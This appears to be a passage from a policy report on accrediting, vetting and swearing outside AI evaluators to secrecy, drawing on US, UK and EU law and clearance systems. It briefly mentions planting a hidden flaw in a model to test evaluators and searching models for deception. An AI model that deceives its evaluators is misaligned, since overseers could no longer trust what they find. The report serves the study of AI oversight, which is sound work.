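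Proficiency tests could work well for AI. NVLAP could give several evaluators the same model, in which NIST had hidden a flaw, and see which of them found it. Defining what the accreditation covers would be harder. NVLAP accredits a laboratory for particular tests, and the laboratory must show that its methods are valid. This suits a fixed test of whether a model answers dangerous chemistry questions, but is much less suited to an open-ended search for deception, because the methods change within months and researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

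NVLAP also could not make it a crime for an evaluator to break a promise of secrecy. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to protect its clients' information through legally enforceable commitments and to make its staff and contractors keep it confidential. In practice, the laboratory can comply by having everyone sign an NDA. If an engineer leaked a client's secrets, NVLAP could act against the laboratory's accreditation, but neither Part 285 nor the standard would make the leak a crime.

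Accreditation belongs to the laboratory, so an engineer who changes jobs is no longer covered by it. A laboratory can also give up its accreditation voluntarily. A duty of secrecy has to continue in both cases, because model weights that an evaluator has seen may still be valuable months later.

NVLAP could share accreditation with another authority, as it already does for laboratories that test voting machines. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, NIST evaluates laboratories through NVLAP and recommends suitable ones to the Election Assistance Commission, an independent federal agency that decides whether to accredit them. Congress could similarly have NVLAP judge an AI evaluator's competence and have another body vet and swear in the individuals.

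### Making outsiders temporary federal staff

The US government can already place some outsiders under a criminal duty of secrecy by making them temporary staff. The federal Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for officers and employees of the United States to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information learned through their official duties, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and face up to one year in prison, a fine, or both. If a developer showed CAISI the weights of an unreleased model in confidence, the weights would very likely count as a trade secret.

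An agency can bring in an outsider in several ways, but section 1905 does not cover all of them.

| Route | Who can use it | Usual limit | Does section 1905 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Individuals with other jobs, paid or unpaid by the agency | 130 days in any 365 | Yes |
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits | Two years, which the agency can extend to four | Yes |
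| Contractor | Any firm the agency hires | The contract sets it | Not by its terms |
| Guest researcher at NIST | People who remain employed elsewhere | The agreement sets it | Not by its terms |

A professor could spend a summer at CAISI as a special government employee and return to teaching in the autumn. An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits a longer project. The assignee can stay on the home employer's payroll, because the Act expressly treats such assignees as federal employees under section 1905. Commercial evaluation firms cannot lend staff this way. A nonprofit such as METR would need an agency to certify that it meets the Act's definition of an eligible organisation, which focuses on those that provide research and similar services to governments or universities.

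Contractors are the largest gap. Section 1905 names a few kinds of outsider, including employees of private companies who join an agency through a particular exchange programme. Congress would probably not have needed to name them if the section already covered everyone who works for the government under contract. If CAISI hired an evaluation firm, the firm's engineers would probably be bound only by their contracts and the general criminal law.

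Congress has closed this gap in other fields. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, chemical companies give the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data, which the agency can share with its contractors. Anyone with access to that data who knowingly and wilfully discloses it to someone not entitled to it can go to prison for up to a year. A similar clause for AI would let CAISI use outside firms without first hiring their engineers.

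Temporary employment makes evaluators less independent. The agency chooses the questions and decides what to publish, which is a serious drawback now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Federal law also generally forbids employees to take part in official matters that affect their outside employer's finances, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. A METR researcher on loan to CAISI might therefore have to stay out of any work that could affect METR's funding.

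The duty also covers only what a person learns through the government job. If the same researcher later worked inside Anthropic under METR's agreement, section 1905 would not apply to what they saw there. A federal appointment alone does not give a researcher access to unreleased models, because the developer must still agree to let CAISI in.

### UK AISI and the British alternatives

UK AISI has more money than CAISI but a similar legal weakness. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute establishes it. Ministers control its budget and could reorganise it at will. It has no legal power to license evaluators, inspect them or demand access to a model. It had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that even a respected government institute can't insist on much. UK AISI also funds outside research, so as an accreditor it would have to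 judge some organisations it pays.

UK AISI's permanent staff are civil servants, who owe duties of confidentiality under the Civil Service Code and their terms of employment. The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties and also covers government contractors, but it protects only certain kinds of information, chiefly on security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. A developer's training method would not normally qualify. The Act might apply if disclosing the method led to a crime or damaged national security work, but that is too uncertain for a developer to rely on. To protect ordinary commercial secrets, UK AISI would need confidentiality agreements with its contractors, much as a developer does.

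Britain has a better template in official statistics. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers who want to study government data from which direct identifiers have been removed. It must publish the conditions for accreditation and the grounds for withdrawing it. A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information from the data can be imprisoned for up to two years. Parliament could adapt much of this scheme for AI evaluators, but it would have to add a right of access to private companies' models.

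No UK government bill would accredit evaluators. The Labour government said in 2024 that it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. A private member's bill that Lord Holmes reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025 proposed an AI Authority that would accredit independent auditors. It also proposed rules requiring businesses that develop or use AI to let those auditors examine their systems. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

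A founding statute does not necessarily give an AI safety institute the power to accredit evaluators. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research centre. Article 12 of the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gave it a basis in law, which makes it harder to abolish. Its tasks include analysing risks and developing evaluation methods, but the article does not empower it to license evaluators or send them into a developer's offices.

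### Private bodies and a new regulator

A private body could start sooner than any of these, because it needs only willing members. Brundage and colleagues proposed one, a non-profit, in a January 2026 paper for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Auditors could agree by contract to its inspections, appeals and fines. But an auditor facing a severe penalty might leave the body, and the body could not prosecute anyone for a leak.

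Private accreditation might do more to protect evaluators from developers. A private body could include the conditions from the researchers' open letter of September 2026 in its criteria, so that an evaluator who accepted a developer's editorial control would lose its accreditation. Developers would then find it harder to choose the evaluator with the most lenient terms. This would only work if developers had a reason to prefer accredited evaluators, such as pressure from insurers, customers or the law.

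In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes an independent clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that claims about AI safety rest on tests by the developers themselves or by vendors they select. Clearinghouse funding could free evaluators from financial dependence on developers, but an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse might lose both its accreditation and its income.

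Private bodies can also come under the influence of the industry they oversee. In the 1970s, people with ties to a maker of boiler parts used their positions at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes safety codes, to cast doubt on a competitor's device. The US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law in 1982. The committee planned under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence needs scrutiny for similar influence, because the AI companies are responsible for setting it up. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance.

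In financial auditing, a private body exercises public powers. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a non-profit corporation in 2002, after a series of accounting frauds. Accounting firms must register with the board before they audit companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. The board inspects the firms and can fine them or revoke their registration. Firms can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also appoints the board's members. A compulsory levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of the board's work, so no single company can punish it by withholding money.

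A similar board for AI would meet almost all the requirements for an accrediting body, but creating it would take an act of Congress. A levy on AI developers would also fall on a handful of very large companies instead of thousands, and each would have much more influence over the board's political future than an ordinary listed company has over its auditors' regulator.

A new government regulator would avoid the conflicts that come with CAISI's existing partnerships, but it would have to compete with CAISI, the evaluators and the developers for the same few specialists. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for the licensing rules looks optimistic for an office that would still be hiring staff.

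### Can an institute police companies whose help it needs?

CAISI and UK AISI can test unreleased models only because developers let them. If CAISI accredited an evaluator and OpenAI refused to admit it, CAISI could criticise the refusal, but OpenAI could respond by giving CAISI less time with its next model. This gives both institutes a reason to accredit only evaluators that developers already like, even if no developer ever threatens them. METR and Redwood acknowledged a similar pressure when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face hack.

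This is a decisive objection to putting a voluntary institute in charge of access. It has less force if the law makes access compulsory, as it does for the EU's AI Office, because developers can't then withdraw it. But if Congress required developers to admit accredited evaluators and kept CAISI's own testing voluntary, developers could still retaliate against CAISI for its accreditation decisions by withdrawing from that testing.

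Congress could reduce this risk by dividing the work. NVLAP could assess evaluators' competence, since it does not need developers to lend it unreleased models. A licensing office could enforce the duty of secrecy, discipline evaluators and settle disputes over access. CAISI could then keep its cooperative relationship with developers and advise the other two on how to test frontier models. CAISI's dependence on developers might still bias its advice, so the licensing office should publish that advice and let evaluators respond to it before ruling against them.

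## Vetting people: security clearance as a model

An accrediting body could find an evaluator competent and independent without knowing whether one of the evaluator's engineers would sell a model's weights. Governments face the same problem with secrets and manage it with security clearances. A clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information, which officials have formally marked as secret because disclosing it could damage national security. Clearance systems combine vetting with a lifelong promise of secrecy and the threat of prison, so they are an obvious model for sworn status.

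### Getting a US clearance

Individuals cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, must sponsor them for a job that requires access, so a researcher cannot start the process just to be ready for such work.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations. Its investigators check police, court and credit records. For Top Secret, the highest of the three levels, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and employers. The CIA and some other agencies add a polygraph test.

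An adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines, covering matters such as foreign influence, money problems and past mishandling of protected information. A single bad fact need not disqualify an applicant, and an old debt that they disclosed and repaid counts against them much less than one they hid. But the adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Rejected applicants can usually respond to written reasons and appeal within the government, but the courts rarely help them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance, and lower courts have mostly declined to review it themselves.

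Getting a clearance takes a long time. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114 days (Homeland Security News Wire, *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*). The slowest 10%, which this average excludes, can take much longer. The official figures may also be unreliable. *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, reports that GAO found 63% of the government's clearance statistics inaccurate or incomplete, and that an error in the timeliness data ran from 2020 to 2024.

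The process may be getting faster. In June 2026, DCSA claimed that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but applicants must still wait for an adjudicator after the check. Agencies can also grant interim access while an investigation continues. This would let an evaluator start sooner, but the developer would be opening its model to someone who had not been fully vetted.

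### The duties that follow

Before seeing anything classified, a new clearance holder signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the US government. The agreement lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing, and it gives the government any money the signer earns from an unauthorised disclosure. The form is a contract, and the criminal penalties come from separate statutes, so a person who never signed it can still commit a crime by leaking.

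A person with a clearance can see a particular file only if whoever controls it also decides that they need it for official work, a condition known as "need-to-know". Under a similar rule for AI, an evaluator studying deception would not receive a model's training data on biology unless the work required it, even if they were trustworthy enough to see it. The rule limits how much one dishonest person can take, but it is hard to apply to the people who run the computers. Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor as a systems administrator, copied a huge number of National Security Agency (NSA) documents that his job did not require him to read.

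Organisations need a clearance too. Under 32 CFR Part 117, a company must obtain a facility clearance from DCSA before it can receive classified information. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a government customer or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which can't nominate itself, and show that a specific contract requires access. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit documents on its ownership, foreign interests and key managers. DCSA examines the company, its parent companies and its private equity backers. It also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, which could be a problem for an evaluator with foreign directors or large foreign donors.

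Facility clearance would be useful for AI even without the rest of the clearance system. The FRONTIER Act does not require independent verification organisations to show that they can protect a copy of the weights, and facility clearance provides a tested way to check that they can. DCSA also returns to inspect cleared companies, so a good written security plan is not enough.

Vetting continues after a person gets access. DCSA runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, and an alert can prompt it to review someone again. Previously, the government might not reinvestigate a cleared person for five or ten years. The new system is still being developed. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 contractors complained about how DCSA handles the alerts and asked for data.

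CIA staff and people with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also let the government review what they write before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the review his agreement with the agency required. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over all his profits from it because he had broken his agreement and the CIA's trust. If evaluators signed similar agreements, the government could delay their safety reports, or punish them for publishing without review, even if the reports revealed no secrets. METR has more freedom in its work with Anthropic, which cannot veto its findings.

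Finally, the government can prosecute. The main offence, in the Espionage Act, covers "information relating to the national defense" and carries up to ten years in prison for each count. In 2024 a judge sentenced Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who had posted secret documents on the chat platform Discord, to 15 years. Teixeira had passed the full investigation for a Top Secret clearance, so a developer should not treat a clearance as proof that someone is safe. A few such cases among millions of cleared people do not prove that vetting fails, though, because nobody can count the leakers it kept out.

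### UK vetting and the notified person

The UK process starts like the American one, with an employer or government department sponsoring the applicant. UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, usually carries out the checks. A Security Check covers criminal, credit and security service records, and is enough for regular access to SECRET material. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to TOP SECRET material, adds a detailed interview and enquiries with people who know the applicant.

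The Official Secrets Act 1989 imposes a duty of secrecy on people whether or not they sign anything, and "signing the Official Secrets Act" only reminds them of it. If a civil servant or government contractor leaks intelligence information, a prosecutor generally has to show that the disclosure was damaging. Section 1 is stricter for members of the intelligence services, who commit a crime by disclosing without authority any information about security or intelligence from their work, even if the disclosure does no harm.

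A minister can extend this strict duty to a named person outside the services by serving a written notice. The person's work must be connected with the intelligence services, and the minister must believe national security requires the notice. The notice lasts five years. The minister can renew it, but must cancel it once the person's work no longer justifies it. The duty continues to cover whatever the person learned while the notice was in force. A breach can lead to up to two years in prison, and the Act provides no public-interest defence.

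Notification is close to sworn status. It applies to an individual, does not depend on a contract, and lets both sides know who is bound. The main difference is that the minister imposes the duty, while a sworn evaluator would formally accept it. In practice, though, a researcher could refuse the work.

In the UK, everyone on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence services, is already a notified person. Members see secret material and publish reports, but the prime minister can require them to remove sensitive passages. Each report must state whether anything has been removed. This is a useful precedent for AI evaluators because it shows that people under a strict personal duty of secrecy can still report regularly to the public. However, the final decision on redactions belongs to the prime minister, who heads the government that the committee is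 scrutinising.

Current law would cover few AI evaluators. A minister could probably notify a researcher who helped GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, test a model. GCHQ's copy of the weights would then fall under the duty, because the Act treats information that the services hold as information about security or intelligence. But a minister could not notify a METR researcher working in Anthropic's offices, because that researcher has no connection with the intelligence services. To cover such researchers, Parliament would have to create a separate power for frontier models and define the information protected.

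### Could a government classify the weights?

The US clearance system protects classified information, and privately made weights ordinarily can't be classified. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, allows an official to classify information only if:

- the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it
- it falls into one of several listed categories, which include scientific and technological matters related to national security
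- its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way the official can describe

The weights of a cyber-capable model could easily meet the last two conditions, but they usually fail the first because a company trained the model with its own money on its own computers. The government could classify a version that it had paid for or trained further on secret data, and it can classify its own test results. Neither step would make the developer's original weights classified, so an engineer who leaked them would not be leaking classified information.

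Nuclear law goes further and can make a private scientist's idea secret from the moment they have it. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who created the data. In 2001 the Energy Department applied it to SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed. A model that had learned to design a working nuclear weapon might contain Restricted Data, but the weights of most models would fall well outside the definition.

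The extent of this power is uncertain. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. Model weights may be easier to restrict than a magazine article, though developers would probably argue that publishing weights is also protected speech.

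Congress could write a similar law for model weights, but it would transform the industry. The weights would be secret even during training, so the engineers who handle them and many data centre staff would need clearances. Developers employ many researchers from abroad, most of whom could not get a full clearance. Nobody could publish the weights of covered models. Customers could presumably still query a model without seeing its weights, but the law would have to permit this explicitly. All this seems excessive just to let a few dozen outsiders study unreleased models. Congress might pass such a law to stop foreign governments from stealing weights, and sworn evaluators would then be a side effect.

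The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a smaller precedent. It lets defence agencies review patent applications. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order can cover inventions made without government money, and violating it can lead to two years in prison. It normally lasts a year at a time, and the inventor can claim compensation. Annual renewal would suit AI well, because weights that are dangerous to release this year may be ordinary in two years. But the Act depends on a patent application, and developers have no reason to include weights in one because they treat them as trade secrets.

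### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump chose a voluntary programme in which the government sees some models early. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that his administration lacked the authority to make such reviews compulsory. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

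One is a classified benchmarking process that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and sets a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. Developers can decline to provide access but can't opt out of being assessed. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says the NSA applies the label through a benchmark "you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

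The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order does not mention weights or specify a level of access. It expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

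The order does little for outside evaluators. It describes trusted partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests that the partners are more likely to be banks and power companies than safety researchers. Agencies may share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but no researcher has a right to receive them. The order also requires suitable protections against leaks by insiders when the government examines a model. These could include vetting, but the order leaves the details to the framework.

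The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details. The White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

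The NSA is keen to use its new role. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his comments did not show that the programme was fully running or that any company had provided a model through it. "Access" could mean anything from ordinary use of a company's service to security tests on a classified network.

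Outsiders have learned little since then. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, a US developer that joined might have to turn away UK AISI. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027 and could propose changes.

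The programme may also be less voluntary than it looks. In June 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. This precedent gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, even where the order allows them to refuse.

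### What clearance would offer evaluators

Clearance would give a developer better information about an evaluator than the developer could get alone. DCSA can search government records that no private company may see, and it can learn about foreign contacts or debts that an applicant would hide from a client. Different developers could also rely on the same government decision, so each company would not have to repeat the checks.

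Cleared evaluators would be especially useful when the test itself is secret. Someone testing a model on nuclear weapons needs to know which answers are dangerously accurate. Since 2024 Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, test its Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency's experts already had clearances, and Claude remained an ordinary commercial product. Outside evaluators with clearances could do similar work on cyberattacks and might check how the NSA sets its classified threshold.

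But the process is too slow to begin after a developer has offered access. An engineer at Apollo Research would wait 206 days, or almost seven months, for a Top Secret clearance, which is longer than Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI. The government could clear a pool of evaluators in advance, but Congress or the president would first have to change the current rules, which require a specific job or contract to justify each clearance.

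Secrecy could also make evaluations less useful to everyone else. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, the policy researcher Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that academics and journalists who study AI risk can't find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently, and that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The effects may reach beyond classified work. The *CAISI Letter* from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that CAISI stopped publishing its findings under orders.

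The most serious objection is that the government would choose its own critics and those of companies it favours or dislikes. An evaluator needs a government sponsor, has little chance in court after a refusal, and can lose access at any time. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An evaluation group could similarly lose all its access because of one outspoken employee.

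Developers have similar reasons for concern. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that if the government helped choose trusted partners, it could use that role to punish companies in conflict with the administration. If an evaluator's clearance depended on the same administration, a harsh report on such a company would be hard to trust, even if it were accurate.

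A month before the order, Hatheway (2026) proposed a different approach in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. A network of independent institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, would test models before and after release and publish the results. This would inform the public better than a review by intelligence agencies. But developers would still have to give the institutes proper access, and they will want to know who the researchers are.

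### Vetting people without classifying the weights

A government could check evaluators' backgrounds without classifying the weights. The US already does something similar for biologists who work with "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the Ebola virus. The laboratory registers with the government and names each person who needs access. The FBI then checks whether federal law disqualifies any of them, for example because of a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts up to three years. The pathogens are not classified, and the scientists normally publish their research without prior review by an intelligence agency. In Britain, UK Security Vetting also checks some airport workers who never handle secret documents.

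A law for AI evaluators could match the depth of each check to what the person might steal. Someone who only sends queries might just need to prove their identity. An evaluator who studies a model's internals on the developer's servers could undergo a records check like the one for biologists. Anyone who could copy the weights, including systems administrators, would need a full investigation with interviews, followed by continuous record checks. Most evaluators would then avoid a seven-month wait.

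The law would also need to prevent the government from rejecting people for their opinions. It could list the grounds for refusal, set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons, and allow appeals to an independent tribunal. Congress should state clearly that courts can review the substance of these decisions, or judges might defer to the government as they do with clearances. A vetted person should be able to work at any developer, which would weaken a developer's excuse for rejecting individual researchers.

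Such a check would find people with a troubling past but miss a respected engineer who has a clean record today and accepts a foreign government's money next month. Developers would therefore still need alarms on large file transfers and limits on what any one person can copy.

Developers should also vet their own staff to the same standard as outside evaluators. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that leading developers were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 is meant to resist criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, but not the strongest state hackers. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, a foreign spy service might not need an evaluator's help, and carefully vetting six evaluators would do little to protect a model that hundreds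 of less thoroughly checked employees could reach.

Vetting alone also doesn't create a duty of secrecy. Passing the FBI's check doesn't oblige a biologist to keep a company's trade secrets, and a similar check wouldn't oblige an AI evaluator to do so unless the law added that duty and a penalty for breaking it.

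## The duty of secrecy in EU law and what enforces it

EU law imposes a duty of secrecy on the experts the European Commission appoints to examine an AI model, but it leaves criminal penalties to the member states. An expert who leaks a model's weights could therefore face prison in one country and only a civil claim in another.

### What experts must keep secret

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, official investigations, public and national security, and classified material. According to the European Union's *Recital 167* (2024), an introductory passage of the Act, the purpose is to ensure cooperation based on trust between national and EU authorities.

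Article 78 mentions source code but not model weights. A closed model's weights would still almost certainly qualify as a trade secret, because they are valuable and the developer works hard to keep them secret. Trade secret claims over other information may be weaker. A University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) blog post notes that Article 78 protects legitimate trade secrets but warns that secrecy claims can make the Act harder to enforce.

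Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 turns this general duty into specific ones. Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have security protocols or access to someone else's. A professor could therefore probably rely on a university's secure facilities. Article 3(4) also holds experts to a rule that Article 78(2) sets for public authorities. Experts may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

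Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is much older and covers every field of EU law. It forbids EU officials and committee members to disclose professional secrets, particularly information about companies. It doesn't mention outside experts, but Article 3(3) of the implementing regulation requires them to comply with it.

In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's lower court held that information is a professional secret only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. A novel training method would easily pass this test. Evidence that a developer broke the law might fail it, because the court also held that a company fined for an infringement has no special claim to keep its details from the public.

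| Provision | What it protects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 78(1), AI Act | Trade secrets, investigations, security interests, classified information | No end date |
| Article 3(2), Regulation 2026/1755 | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of sensitive information | Security protocols last for the appointment; the promise of confidentiality has no end date |
| Article 78(2), AI Act, through Article 3(4) | Data in the expert's hands | Until the expert deletes it |
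| Article 339 TFEU, through Article 3(3) | Professional secrets, especially about companies | Continues after the work ends |

The duty of secrecy can continue after the information it covers has stopped being confidential. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), the EU's highest court held that business information at least five years old has normally lost its confidential nature, unless its owner shows that it is still essential to a company's commercial position. Most frontier models will be commercially obsolete by then, so developers should lose little. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon may still be dangerous after it has stopped earning money. Its developer would then have to rely on Article 78's protection of public security, which does not depend on commercial value.

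### What the Commission can do after a breach

Under Article 3(6) of the implementing regulation, the Commission may end the appointment of an expert who "fails to maintain adequate measures" to protect confidential information. This wording fits a careless expert better than one who has excellent security but leaks on purpose, although the Commission could reasonably treat a deliberate leak as a failure too. The bigger problem is that the Commission cannot dismiss an expert whose appointment has already ended.

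Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation sets a fine or a prison sentence for experts. Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine only the developers of general-purpose models. Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for "operators", a term that covers developers, importers and businesses that use AI, but not the Commission's experts.

Article 99 does apply to one group of outside assessors, the notified bodies that certify certain high-risk AI systems. These organisations must have procedures to keep their clients' information confidential, and one that fails in this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Oddly, the Act sets no such fine for an expert who might handle the weights of a frontier model.

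The EU's general financial rules come closest to providing a fine for experts. The Commission can temporarily exclude a contractor from EU contracts after grave professional misconduct and impose a financial penalty of up to 10% of the contract's value. If it applied these rules to an expert with a €100,000 contract, the penalty could not exceed €10,000, a small sum to someone selling the weights of a frontier model.

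A developer could also sue the expert in a national court under the laws that implement the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. The directive provides for injunctions and damages, and leaves any criminal penalties to the member states. As with a nondisclosure agreement, damages are worth little if the expert has few assets.

### Suing the EU for damages

The EU has much more money than an expert, and under Article 340 TFEU it must compensate people for damage that its institutions or staff unlawfully cause in performing their duties. *Adams v Commission* (Case 145/83) shows that this duty can cover damage from a breach of confidentiality.

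Stanley Adams worked for Hoffmann-La Roche, a drug company in Basle. In 1973 he began giving the Commission confidential documents about the company's anti-competitive practices and asked it not to reveal his name. The Commission later gave Roche edited copies of some documents, which helped the company identify him. A lawyer for Roche told Commission officials that the company was considering criminal action against the informant, but the officials did not warn Adams, who had moved to Italy. The Swiss authorities detained him on 31 December 1974, when he travelled to Switzerland. He later received a suspended one-year sentence for economic espionage.

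*The price of whistle blowing* (2012) describes Adams's lawsuit as one of the first for damages against the European Community, the EU's predecessor. In November 1985 the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had broken its duty of confidentiality by not making every effort to pass on the warning. Adams could recover only half of his losses. The court found him partly to blame because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him and had returned to Switzerland without asking about the risk.

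According to *Mr Stanley Adams* (Hansard, 1986), part of the record of debates in the British Parliament, the court gave the two sides nine months to agree on a sum, and the Commission had still not made an offer when a British minister answered questions about the case the following summer. Adams had been arrested more than 11 years earlier.

The court based its decision on the treaty article that is now Article 339 TFEU, so a developer could bring a similar claim over leaked weights. The developer would have to prove an unlawful act, real damage and a causal link between them. Later judgments also require the breach to be sufficiently serious.

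The causal link could be very hard to prove. If the Commission had made the developer switch off its access logs and the weights later appeared on a public network, the developer might be unable to show whether the leak came from an expert, one of its own employees or a hacker. The Commission could make this fairer by keeping its own access logs and giving them to the court.

The EU could also argue that it is not responsible for what the expert did. In *Sayag v Leduc* (1969), an engineer at Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, caused an accident while driving visitors to a nuclear site in his own car. The Court of Justice held that driving a private car would count as performing official duties only in exceptional circumstances. Selling a model's weights to a rival is even further from an expert's official duties. The developer would then probably have to show that the Commission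 itself was at fault, for example because it never checked the expert's security protocols.

Awards for leaks have also been modest. In *Franchet and Byk v Commission* (2008), two former senior managers at the EU's statistics office won €56,000 in a case that partly concerned leaks to the press. A developer could claim far more if it could prove its losses. The EU would pay any award from its budget. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the Commission a reason to choose experts carefully but does little to deter the experts.

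### Germany's formal pledge

A breach can lead to prison only under national law. Germany has a procedure that closely resembles sworn status. Under the Verpflichtungsgesetz, an Act in force since 1975, a public authority can formally bind people who work for it but are not officials. They are then liable for some of the crimes that officials can commit, including disclosing secrets and taking bribes.

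The procedure is meant to make the person take the duty seriously. An official binds them to it orally and warns them of the criminal consequences of a breach. The person then signs a record. Berlin's *Niederschrift Verpflichtungsgesetz* (2025), an official form for this purpose, is 12 pages long and lists the relevant offences.

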